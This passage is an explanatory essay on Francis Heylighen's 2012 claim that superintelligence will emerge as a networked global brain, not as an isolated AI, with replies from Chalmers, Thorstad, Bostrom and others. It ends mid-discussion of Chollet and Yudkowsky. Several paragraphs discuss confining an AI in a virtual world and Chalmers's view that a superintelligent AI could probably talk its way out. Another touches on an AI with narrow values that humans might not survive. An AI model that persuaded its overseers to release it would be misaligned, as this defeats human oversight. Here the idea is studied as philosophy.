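# Francis Heylighen's argument that superintelligence will emerge as a global brain, not an isolated AI

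## The singularity and the global brain before 2012

In January 2012 the Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argued that an artificial intelligence (AI) sealed off from the world could not become superintelligent, meaning far more intelligent than humans across most tasks. He expected superhuman intelligence to emerge instead from the worldwide network of people, computers, software, data and sensors, which he treats as one intelligent system and calls the global brain. His essay, *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out*, appeared in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, volume 19, issue 1–2. His contribution to the book *Singularity Hypotheses*, which Springer published the same year, is a separate, short commentary on a chapter by Diane Proudfoot.

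Heylighen's essay was one of more than twenty commentaries that the journal gathered on a 2010 article by the philosopher David Chalmers, "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis". Chalmers had taken up a 1965 argument by the statistician I. J. Good that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could then build an even better one. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the name "singularity" in 1983. Chalmers uses the word for a rapid rise to superintelligence as intelligent systems create more intelligent ones, whereas Heylighen uses it for a transition beyond which extrapolation from the present fails, whatever system brings it about.

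### Chalmers's argument of 2010

Uziel Awret (2012), in his *Introduction* to the special issue, lays out Chalmers's argument as three premises and a conclusion:

1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

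"AI" here means artificial intelligence at the human level. AI+ exceeds the human level, and AI++ exceeds it by as much as humans exceed ants. "Before too long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades or years. A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to design intelligent systems, such as a war that destroys the laboratories or an AI's lack of motive to design a successor. The clause "absent defeaters" therefore makes the argument a claim about what intelligent systems would do if nothing stopped them.

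Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it (reproduce its workings in a computer), and that the emulation would be an AI. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, so human designers should be able to produce it too.

The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. If they use what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one they can keep improving, improving it should yield something more intelligent than its makers. His candidates are direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution, and he also considers enhancing human brains.

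Chalmers's third premise depends on gains in intelligence bringing proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. For example, if intelligence is measured on a numerical scale, and a system ten per cent more intelligent than its designer can build a successor ten per cent more intelligent than itself, the gains compound. After 25 such steps, the latest system scores more than ten times as high as the first designer.

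Chalmers argues that a singularity is likely, then asks how people could make it go well. He separates internal constraints, which shape an AI's values, from external constraints, which limit what it can affect. The external constraint most relevant to Heylighen's essay is confinement, which Chalmers calls the "leakproof singularity". Designers would build the AI inside a virtual world where everything it perceived and acted on was simulated, so that even an AI with bad values could do no harm outside. According to Awret's summary, Heylighen replied that confinement would greatly diminish the AI.

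### Where thinking takes place

The brain in a vat is an old philosophical thought experiment in which someone keeps a brain alive in a tank and feeds it artificial signals. Heylighen uses the image for any intelligence cut off from a body and from the world it thinks about. His objection to this idea of intelligence rests on views from cognitive science about where thinking happens.

According to the situated and embodied view of cognition, intelligence depends on continuously sensing and acting on an environment. Someone carrying a full cup of coffee across a room watches the surface, feels the weight shift and keeps correcting her hand, rather than calculating beforehand how the liquid will move. Each correction changes what she sees next. The abstract of *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* roots intelligence in this kind of high-bandwidth loop between senses and movements, where a great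 deal of information passes through at every moment.

The extended mind is the thesis that things outside the skull can be part of a person's thinking. For example, a man who keeps all his appointments in his phone consults it much as other people consult their memory. Chalmers and the philosopher Andy Clark proposed the thesis in a 1998 paper. It also has a small place in Chalmers's singularity argument. Awret reports that one of Chalmers's routes from AI to AI+ runs through brains embedded in a rapidly improving environment, and compares this route with Heylighen's scenario.

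Distributed cognition is thinking or problem-solving that several people and tools carry out jointly. For example, when one person drives through an unfamiliar town while another reads out the map, the navigation is distributed across the driver, the reader and the map.

### The Web as a super-brain

By 2012 Heylighen had spent some sixteen years studying the global brain, the largest available example of distributed cognition. He worked at the Free University of Brussels in cybernetics, the study of how systems pursue their goals in a changing environment. *Conceptions of a Global Brain* (Heylighen, 2011) traces the idea of a planetary brain through several older traditions. In the nineteenth century the sociologist Herbert Spencer compared society to an organism but found nothing in it that resembled a brain. In the 1930s the documentalist Paul Otlet and the novelist H. G. Wells imagined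 a universal, constantly updated store of knowledge. The British physicist Peter Russell coined the phrase "global brain" in 1982, in a book that owed much to the priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin.

Heylighen wanted to explain how and why a new level of organisation would arise, which he thought Russell and others had left out. They had relied partly on an analogy between the number of people the world would soon hold and the number of neurons in a brain, both put at about ten billion. He pointed out that the accepted figure for neurons had since risen to a hundred billion, and that the analogy was coarse anyway.

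When the Web was about five years old, Heylighen and his doctoral student Johan Bollen proposed a way for it to learn by itself. *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain* (Heylighen and Bollen, 1996) starts from the likeness between hyperlinked pages and associative memory, in which one idea calls up another. The Web could not yet learn by itself, because authors had to put in every link by hand. In the brain, under a rule named after Donald Hebb, concepts that people often use together become more strongly connected. Heylighen and Bollen wanted links to work the same way, growing stronger when many users follow them and weaker when few do. If users go from page A to B and on to C, the system also tries out new links from A to C and from B back to A, and shows users only the ones that gather enough strength. Each new link spans at most two steps, but the shortcuts accumulate, so pages that began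 far apart can become directly linked. Heylighen and Bollen tried this on a small web of randomly connected words, which reorganised itself into a meaningful network as users chose links.

Learning in this sense only improves the memory. For thinking, Heylighen and Bollen turned to spreading activation. A query gives certain pages a starting level of activation, and these pages pass it on through their links. A newly reached page *j* receives

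*a*ⱼ = Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ *a*ᵢ

where *a*ᵢ is the activation of page *i* and *w*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the link from *i* to *j*. The process repeats until it reaches a satisfactory answer or the activation dies away. Their example is a dog owner whose dog keeps licking the mirror. A keyword search for "dog", "licking" and "mirror" might find nothing. Activation, however, spreads from "dog" to "animal", from "licking" to "touching" and from "mirror" to "glass", and a page about animals that like to touch glass collects activation from all three. Heylighen (2007), in *The Global Superorganism*, describes a prototype in which the words "building", "work" and "paper" together brought up "office".

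Heylighen and Bollen foresaw a stage beyond thinking, which they called metarationality, at which the Web would form new concepts and rules without anyone entering them. For example, if most recorded cases of mirror-licking dogs also involved a certain nervous disease, the Web could infer that mirror-licking is a symptom. People would remain part of the system. The Web would search its knowledge for gaps and contradictions and send questions to the person most likely to know the answer. With good enough interfaces between nerves and computers, a thought might pass from one user to the Web, to another user and back.

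Heylighen and Bollen believed that this design avoided the main obstacles of forty years of AI research. Programmers had never managed to give a machine all the common-sense facts it needed, whereas millions of Web users would add knowledge in parallel. Traditional AI also required precise formal rules, but associative links can be vague and depend on context. AI researchers had tended to treat knowledge as an encoding of outside reality. In the super-brain, the network would generate candidate knowledge, and its users would select what worked.

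### Society as a superorganism

In Heylighen's theory, human society is the body that the global brain serves. The theory treats society as a superorganism, a living system whose parts are themselves organisms, as in an ant nest or a beehive. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Social Superorganism and its Global Brain* gives a short version, with individuals as the cells and communication channels as the nerves. Heylighen worked out the comparison in detail in 2007. Mines and farms take in raw material as a mouth does, refineries digest it, and transport networks distribute it like blood vessels. Society is also an open system, taking in matter and energy and giving off waste and heat.

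Heylighen saw the Internet as the global brain's nervous system. It already stored and transmitted information well, and was beginning to sense and act through cameras, remotely controlled robot arms and online orders. Deciding was the hardest function to automate, but he saw early versions of it in market prices and in Google's PageRank, a procedure that rates a page highly when other highly rated pages link to it.

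Heylighen wrote that human society is probably closer to a sponge or a slime mould, whose cells can survive alone, than to a beehive, because people waver between solidarity and selfishness. In 2011 he concluded that humanity was not yet a superorganism. Evolution has rarely turned competing individuals into parts of a cooperating whole, since free riders, who take the benefits and contribute nothing, tend to exploit any group that cooperates. He and the social scientist Donald Campbell had suggested that shared culture restrains free riders, because the majority presses a lone dissenter to follow its rules. Knowledge also helps cooperation, because people who share it still have it.

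On this account, the global brain organises itself, and nobody plans or runs it. In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, a companion paper of 2007, Heylighen explains how order can appear without a planner. He starts from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's result that any system whose changes are not completely reversible leaves its unstable states and settles into more stable ones. Systems theorists call a set of states that a system can enter but not leave an attractor. An attractor with a single state is a fixed point, like the resting place of a marble at the bottom of a bowl.

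Heylighen attributed most coordination among people to stigmergy, a term from the study of social insects. In stigmergy, one individual's action leaves a trace in a shared medium, and the trace prompts someone else to act. His favourite example was Wikipedia, where a few dozen people who have never met or exchanged a message may edit an article over several years, each reacting to the text the last one left. He compared this to taking notes on a hard problem, which lets one part of the brain record its result on paper for other parts to use.

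Heylighen told the AI researcher Ben Goertzel in H+ Magazine in March 2011 that the finished global brain would suggest a range of approaches whenever a person or group did not know how to proceed. With more data and better algorithms, its suggestions would improve until any individual human intelligence "pales in comparison". He did not expect anyone to measure the difference. A hedgehog can solve problems that a magpie cannot, and vice versa, so in his view a single scale like IQ has no meaning outside one species.

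### From metasystem transition to singularity

Heylighen took his account of how such a system could arise from the Russian-American computer scientist Valentin Turchin. In *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977), Turchin used the term metasystem transition for the step by which separate systems become parts of a new system at a higher level of organisation, as when single cells formed multicellular organisms. He also applied the idea to nervous systems, which progress from simple reflexes to fixed combinations of reflexes, then to learning and then to thinking. The learning Web and the thinking Web of 1996 apply the last two of these levels to a computer network.

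The link to the singularity came in 2007, when Heylighen adopted a growth model by Andrey Korotayev and colleagues. In it *N* is the world's population, *T* is the level of technology, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants:

d*N*/d*t* = *a*(*bT* − *N*)*N*

d*T*/d*t* = *cNT*

Under the first equation, population grows until it reaches the ceiling *bT*, the number of people that current technology can support. Under the second, technology grows faster the more technology there already is and the more people there are to invent things. If population stays close to its ceiling, *N* is roughly *bT*, and the second equation becomes d*T*/d*t* = *cbT*². Starting from *T*₀, its solution is *T* = *T*₀/(1 − *cbT*₀*t*). Unlike exponential growth, this becomes infinite at a finite time, *t* = 1/(*cbT*₀), which mathematicians call a singularity. The model accounts for more than 99 per cent of the variation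 in world population from 500 BC to 1962, after which families grew smaller and it stopped fitting. Heylighen suggested that the feedback had continued in another form, with better health, education and wealth now making each person more inventive.

Among projections of this kind, Vinge's date was between 2005 and 2030, the futurist Ray Kurzweil's was 2045, and the latest, from a study of population and financial data, was around 2052. Heylighen settled on about 2040, give or take a decade or two, but said he put little weight on the number. He interpreted the approaching infinity as the sign of a metasystem transition, after which humanity and its technology would function as one system at a level of intelligence that people cannot now imagine.

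Four years later he no longer expected the acceleration to continue. In the H+ Magazine interview he predicted that the move to the global brain would follow an S-curve, with nearly exponential growth at first, then steady growth, then a provisional halt. He suspected that the steady phase had already begun around 2000, because people were too overwhelmed by change to innovate any faster. He still expected spectacular inventions, but he thought the basic infrastructure of the global brain was already in place and mostly needed to be deployed and improved.

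## 2012: why Heylighen thought an isolated AI would stall, and the replies

In his essay, Heylighen argues that an AI working alone inside a computer would fall short of superintelligence because it would lack the knowledge that comes from acting in the world, it would have no values for judging what matters, and its self-improvement would level off instead of accelerating.

In *The Singularity: A Reply*, published later in 2012, Chalmers counted Heylighen among seven "wholehearted" sceptics across 26 commentaries. The label fits only in Chalmers's own sense of "singularity", because Heylighen did expect a leap to superhuman intelligence, through the global brain. Chalmers also listed him with three others as not really engaging the premises. That seems a little harsh, because if self-improvement does settle down, one of those premises, the step from AI+ to AI++, fails.

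### Knowledge that comes from acting

Heylighen held that people learn most of what they know about the world by interacting with it. A child who has stacked and toppled blocks knows much about weight and balance that nobody told her and that she could not put into words. A computer without a body depends on someone writing such things down.

One of his examples is Cyc, a project the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to enter common-sense knowledge by hand as logical statements. After more than 25 years, Cyc still lacked the common sense of a child. Another is IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011 by searching a huge store of text for likely answers. People had written that text, and Watson could not check it against the world. Robots can sense and act, but Heylighen put the robots of the time at about the level of insects.

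These examples show how far AI had to go in 2012, but they are weaker evidence about what is possible, since Chalmers's first premise allows centuries. Chalmers also replied more directly that if a body and a culture are essential to intelligence, designers can build them in. His argument applies just as well to an AI in a robotic body, surrounded by other intelligent systems. Alternatively, people who emulate a brain could also simulate its physical and cultural surroundings, though this would take more computing power and time than emulating the brain alone. In answer to another commentator, he guessed that researchers could simulate brain cells and their connections very well by 2100, and he allowed a second century for whatever structure remained and a third for "embodiment and environmental interactions".

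Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who worked at the Singularity Institute, took the same position that year in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, a chapter of the Springer volume. They did not assume that early AIs would be disembodied or confined to one place, so they did not count objections to such AIs as objections to an intelligence explosion.

Both replies defend the singularity by dropping the assumption that the AI is isolated. They leave open whether an AI that stayed isolated would stall. Chalmers had already conceded some ground on this question in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), where he intended confinement only for the early stages, so that designers could study an AI before giving it access to the real world. He thought perfect confinement impossible, or at least pointless, because an AI that nobody observes is of no use, and anything its makers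 observe can influence them. A superintelligent AI that knew something of human psychology could probably talk its way out, so its makers would also have to stop information about people from getting in.

Heylighen thought this kind of deprivation would cripple an AI. Chalmers also expected an intelligence explosion inside a virtual world to be limited, at least in the near future, but his reason was computing power. An AI inside a simulation can use only the capacity of the computer that runs it, and simulating a whole physical world takes an enormous amount of that capacity. He added that the limit "may not be a bad thing", since it would leave time to examine the AI. They therefore disagree on a fairly narrow question, whether isolation would still hold back an AI that had all the computing power it could use.

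### What a mind without senses could think about

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) came back to isolated minds because some critics say language models cannot think, since they have no senses. He imagines a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything and has no mental imagery. Such a being seems conceivable, and he takes that as a reason to believe it possible, unless someone can show that thinking has a hidden nature that ties it to the senses.

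He considers the likely candidates, including the theories that all concepts are built from sensory experience, that all thinking involves the body, and that all thinking depends on actively using tools in the environment. In each case he finds good support for a weak version, which covers some thinking, but little for the strong version, which covers all of it. He points out that his and Clark's original argument for the extended mind compares processes outside the head with ordinary thinking inside it, and so assumes that some thinking is not extended.

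According to Chalmers, a pure thinker could do arithmetic, prove that there are infinitely many primes, and reason about itself, logic and causes. It could suppose that the outside world contains certain quantities related by certain laws. If it could observe its own thoughts, it might develop a small science of them. It could not fully grasp what "red" means. It also could not think about water or Barack Obama as people do, because such thoughts depend on some connection with the thing itself.

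This counts against Heylighen if an AI mainly needs mathematics and programming to improve itself, since it seems possible to do both by thought alone. But if superintelligence includes knowing how to cure a disease, which takes experiments on real tissue, it supports him. Chalmers had allowed for such a split in 2010, when he restated his argument without the notion of general intelligence. The restated argument also answers Heylighen's complaint that no single scale of intelligence applies across species. It needs one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and other abilities that people care about and that rise along with it. One way it could fail, Chalmers wrote, is that programming ability might rise sharply while the ability to solve scientific or social problems did not. Heylighen's point about knowledge is a good reason to expect that outcome in an isolated AI, even if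 it does not show that the AI would stop improving altogether.

An AI that has no body but can exchange text with people is not isolated. Chalmers argues that a pure thinker with such a connection could think about water and Obama, because the people writing to it have dealings with water and know of Obama. It would still miss part of what "red" means to someone who can see, but it could learn scientific laws and a great deal of history from what people told it.

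### Where values come from

An agent always has more facts to consider and more things to try than it has time for, so it needs some sense of what matters, which Heylighen calls its values. Evolution gave animals hunger, pain and curiosity. Human culture added many more values, and each person's experience adjusts them. Heylighen did not believe that designers could simply build all this into an AI. Without it, an AI would have no good basis for choosing between possible changes to itself, and its progress would slow down.

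Chalmers found it "intriguing" that a lack of values, like a lack of energy or money, might stop an intelligence explosion. But the only reason he found in Heylighen's essay to expect such a lack was that values require a rich environment, so the worry does not apply to an AI that has one.

That answer is sound, but it doesn't cover an AI in a sparse virtual world. The two men were also closer on how values arise than the exchange suggests. In 2010 Chalmers had described how programmers might set an AI's values directly by writing its utility function, a rule that scores how desirable outcomes are. Heylighen rejected this kind of installation by fiat. But Chalmers doubted that AI would be built by direct programming. If it came from machine learning or artificial evolution instead, designers could only influence its values, by rewarding or selecting for certain actions. Heylighen's account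 of how humans get their values is not very different.

A harder question for Heylighen is why an AI would need values as rich as a person's to improve itself. A program that looks for faster code or shorter proofs has a clear measure of success, which its designers can write in a few lines. Chalmers leaned towards David Hume's view that a system with any level of intelligence can have any values. If so, an AI with one narrow aim could become very intelligent in pursuing it. Chalmers gives the example of a system that values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence, and he would not expect humans to survive it in the long run. Poor values would then make an AI dangerous but would not limit its intelligence. To answer this objection, Heylighen would have to show that a narrow aim cannot guide an AI to broad abilities, and his remarks on where human values come from do not settle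 that.

### Does self-improvement run down?

Heylighen's third argument applies Ashby's result about attractors to a program that works only on itself. Each version depends entirely on the one before, so the process is closed, and Heylighen expected it to end in a state that further rounds would not change. He illustrated this with a pocket calculator. If you enter 100 and keep pressing the square-root key, the display shows 10, then 3.16, 1.78 and 1.33. The numbers approach 1, which further presses leave unchanged because 1 is its own square root.

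Repeatedly pressing the squaring key has the opposite result. Starting from 100, it gives 10,000, then 100,000,000, and the numbers grow without limit. Both processes are closed, since nothing enters from outside, and both have 1 as a fixed point. But starting from 1.01, taking the square root gives about 1.005, which is closer to 1, while squaring gives 1.0201, which is further away. Whether a closed process settles down therefore depends on its rule, and Heylighen needs a separate argument that self-improvement behaves more like taking roots than like squaring.

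His second illustration comes nearer to one. A compiler translates code written by people into instructions for a machine, and an optimising compiler also makes the translated program run faster. Heylighen imagined an optimising compiler working on its own code. The first round might double its speed, the second multiply it by 1.3 and the third by 1.1, for a total speedup of 2 × 1.3 × 1.1 = 2.86. If the gains keep shrinking at about that rate, the total levels off at roughly 3.

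A real compiler would stop even sooner, because the second round applies the same rules to the same source code and so produces the same program as the first. But this happens because the compiler gets faster without getting better at compiling. It never finds new methods, whereas Chalmers expected more intelligent AIs to keep finding them.

Shrinking gains do not guarantee a ceiling either. Suppose the first round multiplies an AI's ability by 2, the second by 3/2, the third by 4/3 and so on. The gains fall from 100 per cent to 50, then 33, then 25, and eventually come as close to zero as one likes. Yet each numerator cancels the next denominator, so that after *n* rounds the total is

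2 × 3/2 × 4/3 × … × (*n* + 1)/*n* = *n* + 1

and this has no upper limit. In general, if round *k* multiplies ability by 1 + *g*ₖ, where *g*ₖ is positive, the total stays bounded exactly when the sum *g*₁ + *g*₂ + *g*₃ + … does. The compiler's gains of 1, 0.3 and 0.1, continued in the same way, have a finite sum. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite.

Growth without a ceiling can still be too slow to count as an explosion. At one round a year, this second AI would add the same amount of ability each year and take 99 years to become 100 times as able as it was at the start. Chalmers's argument requires the step from AI+ to AI++ to take decades at most, so the rounds would have to get shorter, the gains larger, or both.

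Heylighen's argument is stronger for real computers, because their memory is finite. A sealed machine that follows fixed rules must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat itself, so it does end in an attractor. But even 1,000 bits of memory allow more than 10³⁰⁰ states, and the argument doesn't establish how intelligent the machine will be when it starts to repeat. Chalmers accepted that physics limits intelligence, but claimed that humans are probably nowhere near those limits.

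Heylighen's best evidence comes from artificial life, simulations in which simple programs copy themselves with random errors and compete to survive. New forms appear for a while, and then the simulation stops producing anything really new. Unlike the calculator example, this is a record of what closed systems have done, although the simulated worlds were very simple and a richer one might last longer. Chalmers thought artificial evolution had "some strong accomplishments" for its first few decades. But after objections from other commentators, he decided to give the argument from evolution a secondary role and rely mainly on brain emulation.

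### Chalmers's fixed step, and what it leaves to prove

Chalmers had already, in 2010, called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to a singularity. In his example, a 10 per cent gain in intelligence leads to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Even if this continued for ever, the total gain would be only about 21 per cent.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott pressed this objection in his own commentary, arguing that a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the last, reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked a definition. A later system counts as the next in the series only if its intelligence exceeds its creator's by at least as much as the first AI+ exceeded its own creator. The increases therefore cannot shrink towards zero, so the series has no limit of the kind McDermott described.

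The reply is correct, but someone still has to show that each AI in the series can build the next. If gains shrink, an AI will eventually build a successor that is better by less than δ, and by definition the series ends there. Chalmers agreed that one could question whether each AI can build the next. That claim rests on the assumption of proportionate gains behind his third premise, which he calls the proportionality thesis.

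Whether an AI meets the definition also depends on how its gains are measured. Measured as differences, an AI whose ability goes 1, 2, 3, 4 gains the same amount each time and meets the definition at every step. But in 2010 Chalmers suggested treating δ as a ratio, with superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, say 100 times. The same AI then fails at its second step, since 3 is only one and a half times 2, even though it eventually reaches 100.

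If the thesis is read as a ratio, it does not have to hold for ever, because 49 gains of 10 per cent are enough to multiply intelligence by 100. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad objects that Chalmers's evidence shows the thesis holding at some points in time, whereas a singularity needs it to hold at every point. "Every point" is too strong, because Chalmers had restricted the thesis to a limited range of steps. But it does have to hold throughout that range, and his evidence comes from the bottom of it. He observes that the gap between Alan Turing and an average person is small on the scale he has in mind, but was enough for Turing to invent the computer while the average person invented nothing important. The *Summary* adds that Chalmers conflates intelligence with the ability to design things.

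Chalmers admitted that he had no knockdown argument that AI++ is possible, and was mildly disappointed that no commentator had focused on the proportionality thesis. He thought it would be extremely surprising if evolution had come close to the highest possible intelligence. He also thought speed might make up for much of a shortfall in intelligence. A being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years would be far beyond humans, even if it were no cleverer than those geniuses.

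In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) listed Heylighen among critics who question the idea of general intelligence or its use in the singularity hypothesis, but focused his own challenge on the assumed rate of growth. Heylighen's argument about attractors also challenges that assumption, but Thorstad adds measurements of research productivity, which Heylighen's argument lacked. Each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. The productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014.

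Drug and chip researchers ran experiments, read one another's papers and sold their products, yet their returns still fell. This suggests that diminishing returns come mainly from the problems themselves, because the easier ones are solved first, rather than from isolation. But computer chips kept improving at their usual pace during those years because companies kept adding researchers and money. An AI confined to one computer could not get outside help in that way.

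## 2012 to 2017: why he expected the network to become superintelligent, and the objections

Heylighen thought the Internet already had the outside input that a sealed AI would lack. People constantly add new facts, pictures and arguments to it, so it never works only on its own earlier output, and he did not expect it to settle into an attractor.

The network also has something like a body. Its sensors include cameras and anyone who types in what they have just seen. Its effectors, the parts that act on the world, include robot arms and the people who pack and deliver online orders. It has far more sensors and effectors than any single robot, and far more information flows between them. If intelligence comes from high-bandwidth loops between sensing and acting, as Heylighen believed, this gives the network a large advantage.

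However, counting those sensors and effectors overstates the network's abilities, because many of them have nothing to do with one another. A traffic camera in Lisbon and a delivery van in Osaka belong to the same network, but what the camera records doesn't affect where the van goes. The woman carrying her coffee has only a few senses, yet all of them bear on her next movement.

Heylighen's example of how a network could acquire values was Google's PageRank. Someone who links to a page usually thinks it worth a visit, and PageRank adds up these choices. Suppose there are only three pages, and leave aside a correction that Google adds. Page A links to B and C, B links only to C, and C links only to A. PageRank divides each page's score equally among the pages it links to, so the scores *a*, *b* and *c* must satisfy

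*a* = *c*, *b* = *a*/2, *c* = *a*/2 + *b*

If the scores add up to 1, A and C get 0.4 each and B gets 0.2. A has only one incoming link, but it scores as high as C, which has two, because A's link comes from a page with a high score. No engineer had to decide that A was a good page. Heylighen saw this as a way for the network to learn what people care about from what they do. Links are a rough guide to that, since people also link to pages because the pages are shocking or funny.

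Heylighen thought all these parts could come to work together without anyone directing them. People who deal with one another lose time, money and effort to delays, misunderstandings and conflicting actions, which he called friction. Someone who needs a part for an old tractor and someone who has that part in a barn would both gain from a sale, but before the Internet they would probably never have met. Once finding each other takes almost no effort, such exchanges happen without a planner. By 2014 Heylighen's research group was building a simulation of this process. Its agents pass problems and opportunities along the links between them, and a link grows stronger whenever the agents benefit from what passes along it. Lower friction also helps people who send out a million fraudulent emails, so coordination that arises without a planner need not be the kind most people want.

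### Would AI catch up with the network?

People are central to this scheme because they understand and judge things that the computers of 2012 handled badly. Heylighen expected the balance to shift gradually towards technology, but he did not think AI would overtake the network, because any advance in AI improves the network too. If someone puts a better translation program online, the whole system gets better at translating.

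As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose people contribute a constant 100 units of problem-solving ability to the network, and AI contributes 1 unit, which doubles every year. The network's ability is the sum of the two.

| Year | People | AI | Network | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | 1% |
| 5 | 100 | 32 | 132 | 24% |
| 7 | 100 | 128 | 228 | 56% |
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 | 1,124 | 91% |

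As Heylighen predicted, the network leads AI alone in every row, each time by 100 units. But by year ten it would lose only about 9 per cent of its ability if everyone stopped taking part, so the network can stay ahead even when AI supplies nearly all of its ability.

The network's lead over an isolated AI is also partly a matter of definition. Since the network includes the AI, it must be ahead as long as people contribute something without hindering the AI. But they may well hinder it. If a program has to wait a day for someone to approve a step it could have taken in a second, people and AI together may achieve less than the AI would alone.

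Heylighen could answer that the contributions of people and AI multiply instead of adding up. The network's ability would then rise from 100 to 102,400 over the ten years, and it would be zero without people. This model supports his view much better, but it assumes that people will keep supplying something AI needs. His argument that AI improves the network does not support that assumption.

The argument also assumes that whoever builds a better AI shares it. A company that keeps its best system to itself improves its own position, and the rest of the network gains only what the company chooses to release.

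### The return to Eden

In *Return to Eden*, Heylighen (2013) described what he expected the global brain to be able to do within a few decades. He borrowed four attributes of God and gave each a practical meaning. Omniscience means having the knowledge people need to solve their problems. Omnipresence means being available anywhere at any time, and omnipotence means providing any product or service at negligible cost. Omnibenevolence means aiming at the greatest happiness for the greatest number.

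In a HuffPost summary (2014), a supporter lists the technologies behind each. AI and online courses would bring knowledge to everyone, wearable computers and connected household objects would make the system available everywhere, and robots and 3D printers would make goods cheap. The supporter admits that omnibenevolence is the hardest of the four to justify and supports it only with trends, saying that people who are better educated, richer and more connected tend to be less violent.

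A greater difficulty is that the first three attributes are abilities, while the fourth is an aim. Even if prosperity makes people kinder, that gives little reason to expect kindness from a system in which technology does more and more of the work.

Heylighen did foresee dangers. In a tightly connected system, one failure can set off others. People might lose abilities they no longer use, or turn against change that comes too fast. He also warned of "psychological parasites", which spread from person to person and make people lose touch with reality. These are a problem for his account of values, because if an idea can spread by being catchy rather than good, a system that learns from people's choices will learn to value it too. His proposed precautions included a "global immune system".

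Heylighen did not name an AI takeover among the main dangers. In a later summary of the same work, he mentioned superintelligent robots only as a source of the gloomy predictions he wanted to counter. He thought these predictions neglected both the promises and the limitations of self-organisation. In *The Global Brain as a Model of the Future Information Society*, Heylighen (2017) again described the network as a nervous system for society, but now as a "potentially" more intelligent one whose development needed guidance.

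### Could a single AI get there first?

*Return to Eden?* became chapter ten of *The End of the Beginning*, a book that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel edited with his father Ted (Heylighen, 2015, *Book "The End of the Beginning" finally published!*). The next chapter, Clément Vidal's *Distributing Cognition* (2015), reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. Vidal argues that people keep moving functions of the brain, such as memory, navigation and reasoning, into outside tools, and that this is leading to a planetary intelligence.

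*Dialogue 11.1* (2015) raises the obvious objection that individual AI systems could become superintelligent and dominant before a benevolent global brain develops. One speaker congratulates the other on a paper that "stakes out an extreme position with gusto" and makes such a global brain seem plausible, but sees no strong argument that it is particularly likely compared with disasters of this kind. The published description does not name the speaker, who is probably Ben Goertzel, as the book's editor. The dialogue's number suggests that it accompanies Vidal's chapter, not Heylighen's.

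Goertzel also expected a global brain. Introducing his 2011 interview with Heylighen in H+ Magazine, he described his own version, in which powerful AI systems would deliberately guide the world's computer networks. Elsewhere he predicted that early AI systems would join with people and simpler programs in a global brain, which would become superintelligent rather than any individual AI doing so. If he is the speaker in the dialogue, his complaint is about how confident anyone can be. He made the same complaint against the other side in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015), a review of a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, where he objected that arguments that catastrophe was possible were often treated as arguments that it was likely.

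His dates in that review make the objection more pressing. He expected human-level AI within one or two decades, and a transformation of the world well under 16 years after that. On those estimates, a superintelligent AI might arrive at about the time Heylighen expected the global brain to mature, and it is hard to say which would come first.

Heylighen's idea fits one of the three forms of superintelligence in Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014). This is collective superintelligence, in which a large number of lesser minds are organised so that together they vastly outperform any existing thinking system. (The other forms are a mind like a human one but much faster, and a mind that is better in quality.) Such a collective does best on problems that people can split into parts and work on separately. Bostrom thought that better networks and organisations would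 mostly raise humanity's abilities gradually, and that machine intelligence could go much further. He allowed that the Internet might improve until it lacked only one crucial ingredient, and then become superintelligent when someone supplied it, but he regarded this as a version of the route through AI. In the table above, Bostrom's focus corresponds to the last column and Heylighen's to the one before it.

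### Chollet and Yudkowsky on where intelligence lies

In his short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), which shares its title with his book, Bostrom called human brain power arguably the chief limit on how fast civilisation develops. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software for building neural networks, took the opposite view in *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He wrote that brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI, and that people's problem-solving ability lies mostly in their tools, books and institutions. He argued that civilisation as a whole will create superhuman AI, and that this AI will be no more able than an individual person to build something greater than itself.

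Heylighen could have written much of this, including Chollet's attack on the idea of intelligence as a "brain in jar". The similarity is not enough to show that Chollet drew on him, because the image is old and the view of cognition behind it was widely known.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) disputed Chollet's essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had cited a theorem that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems, and concluded that there is no general intelligence, only intelligence fitted to a particular situation. Yudkowsky replied that the real world contains patterns, and that some methods can learn a much wider range of them than others.

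He illustrated this with Laplace's rule of succession, a way to predict a coin of unknown bias. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule puts the chance of heads on the next toss at

(*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2)

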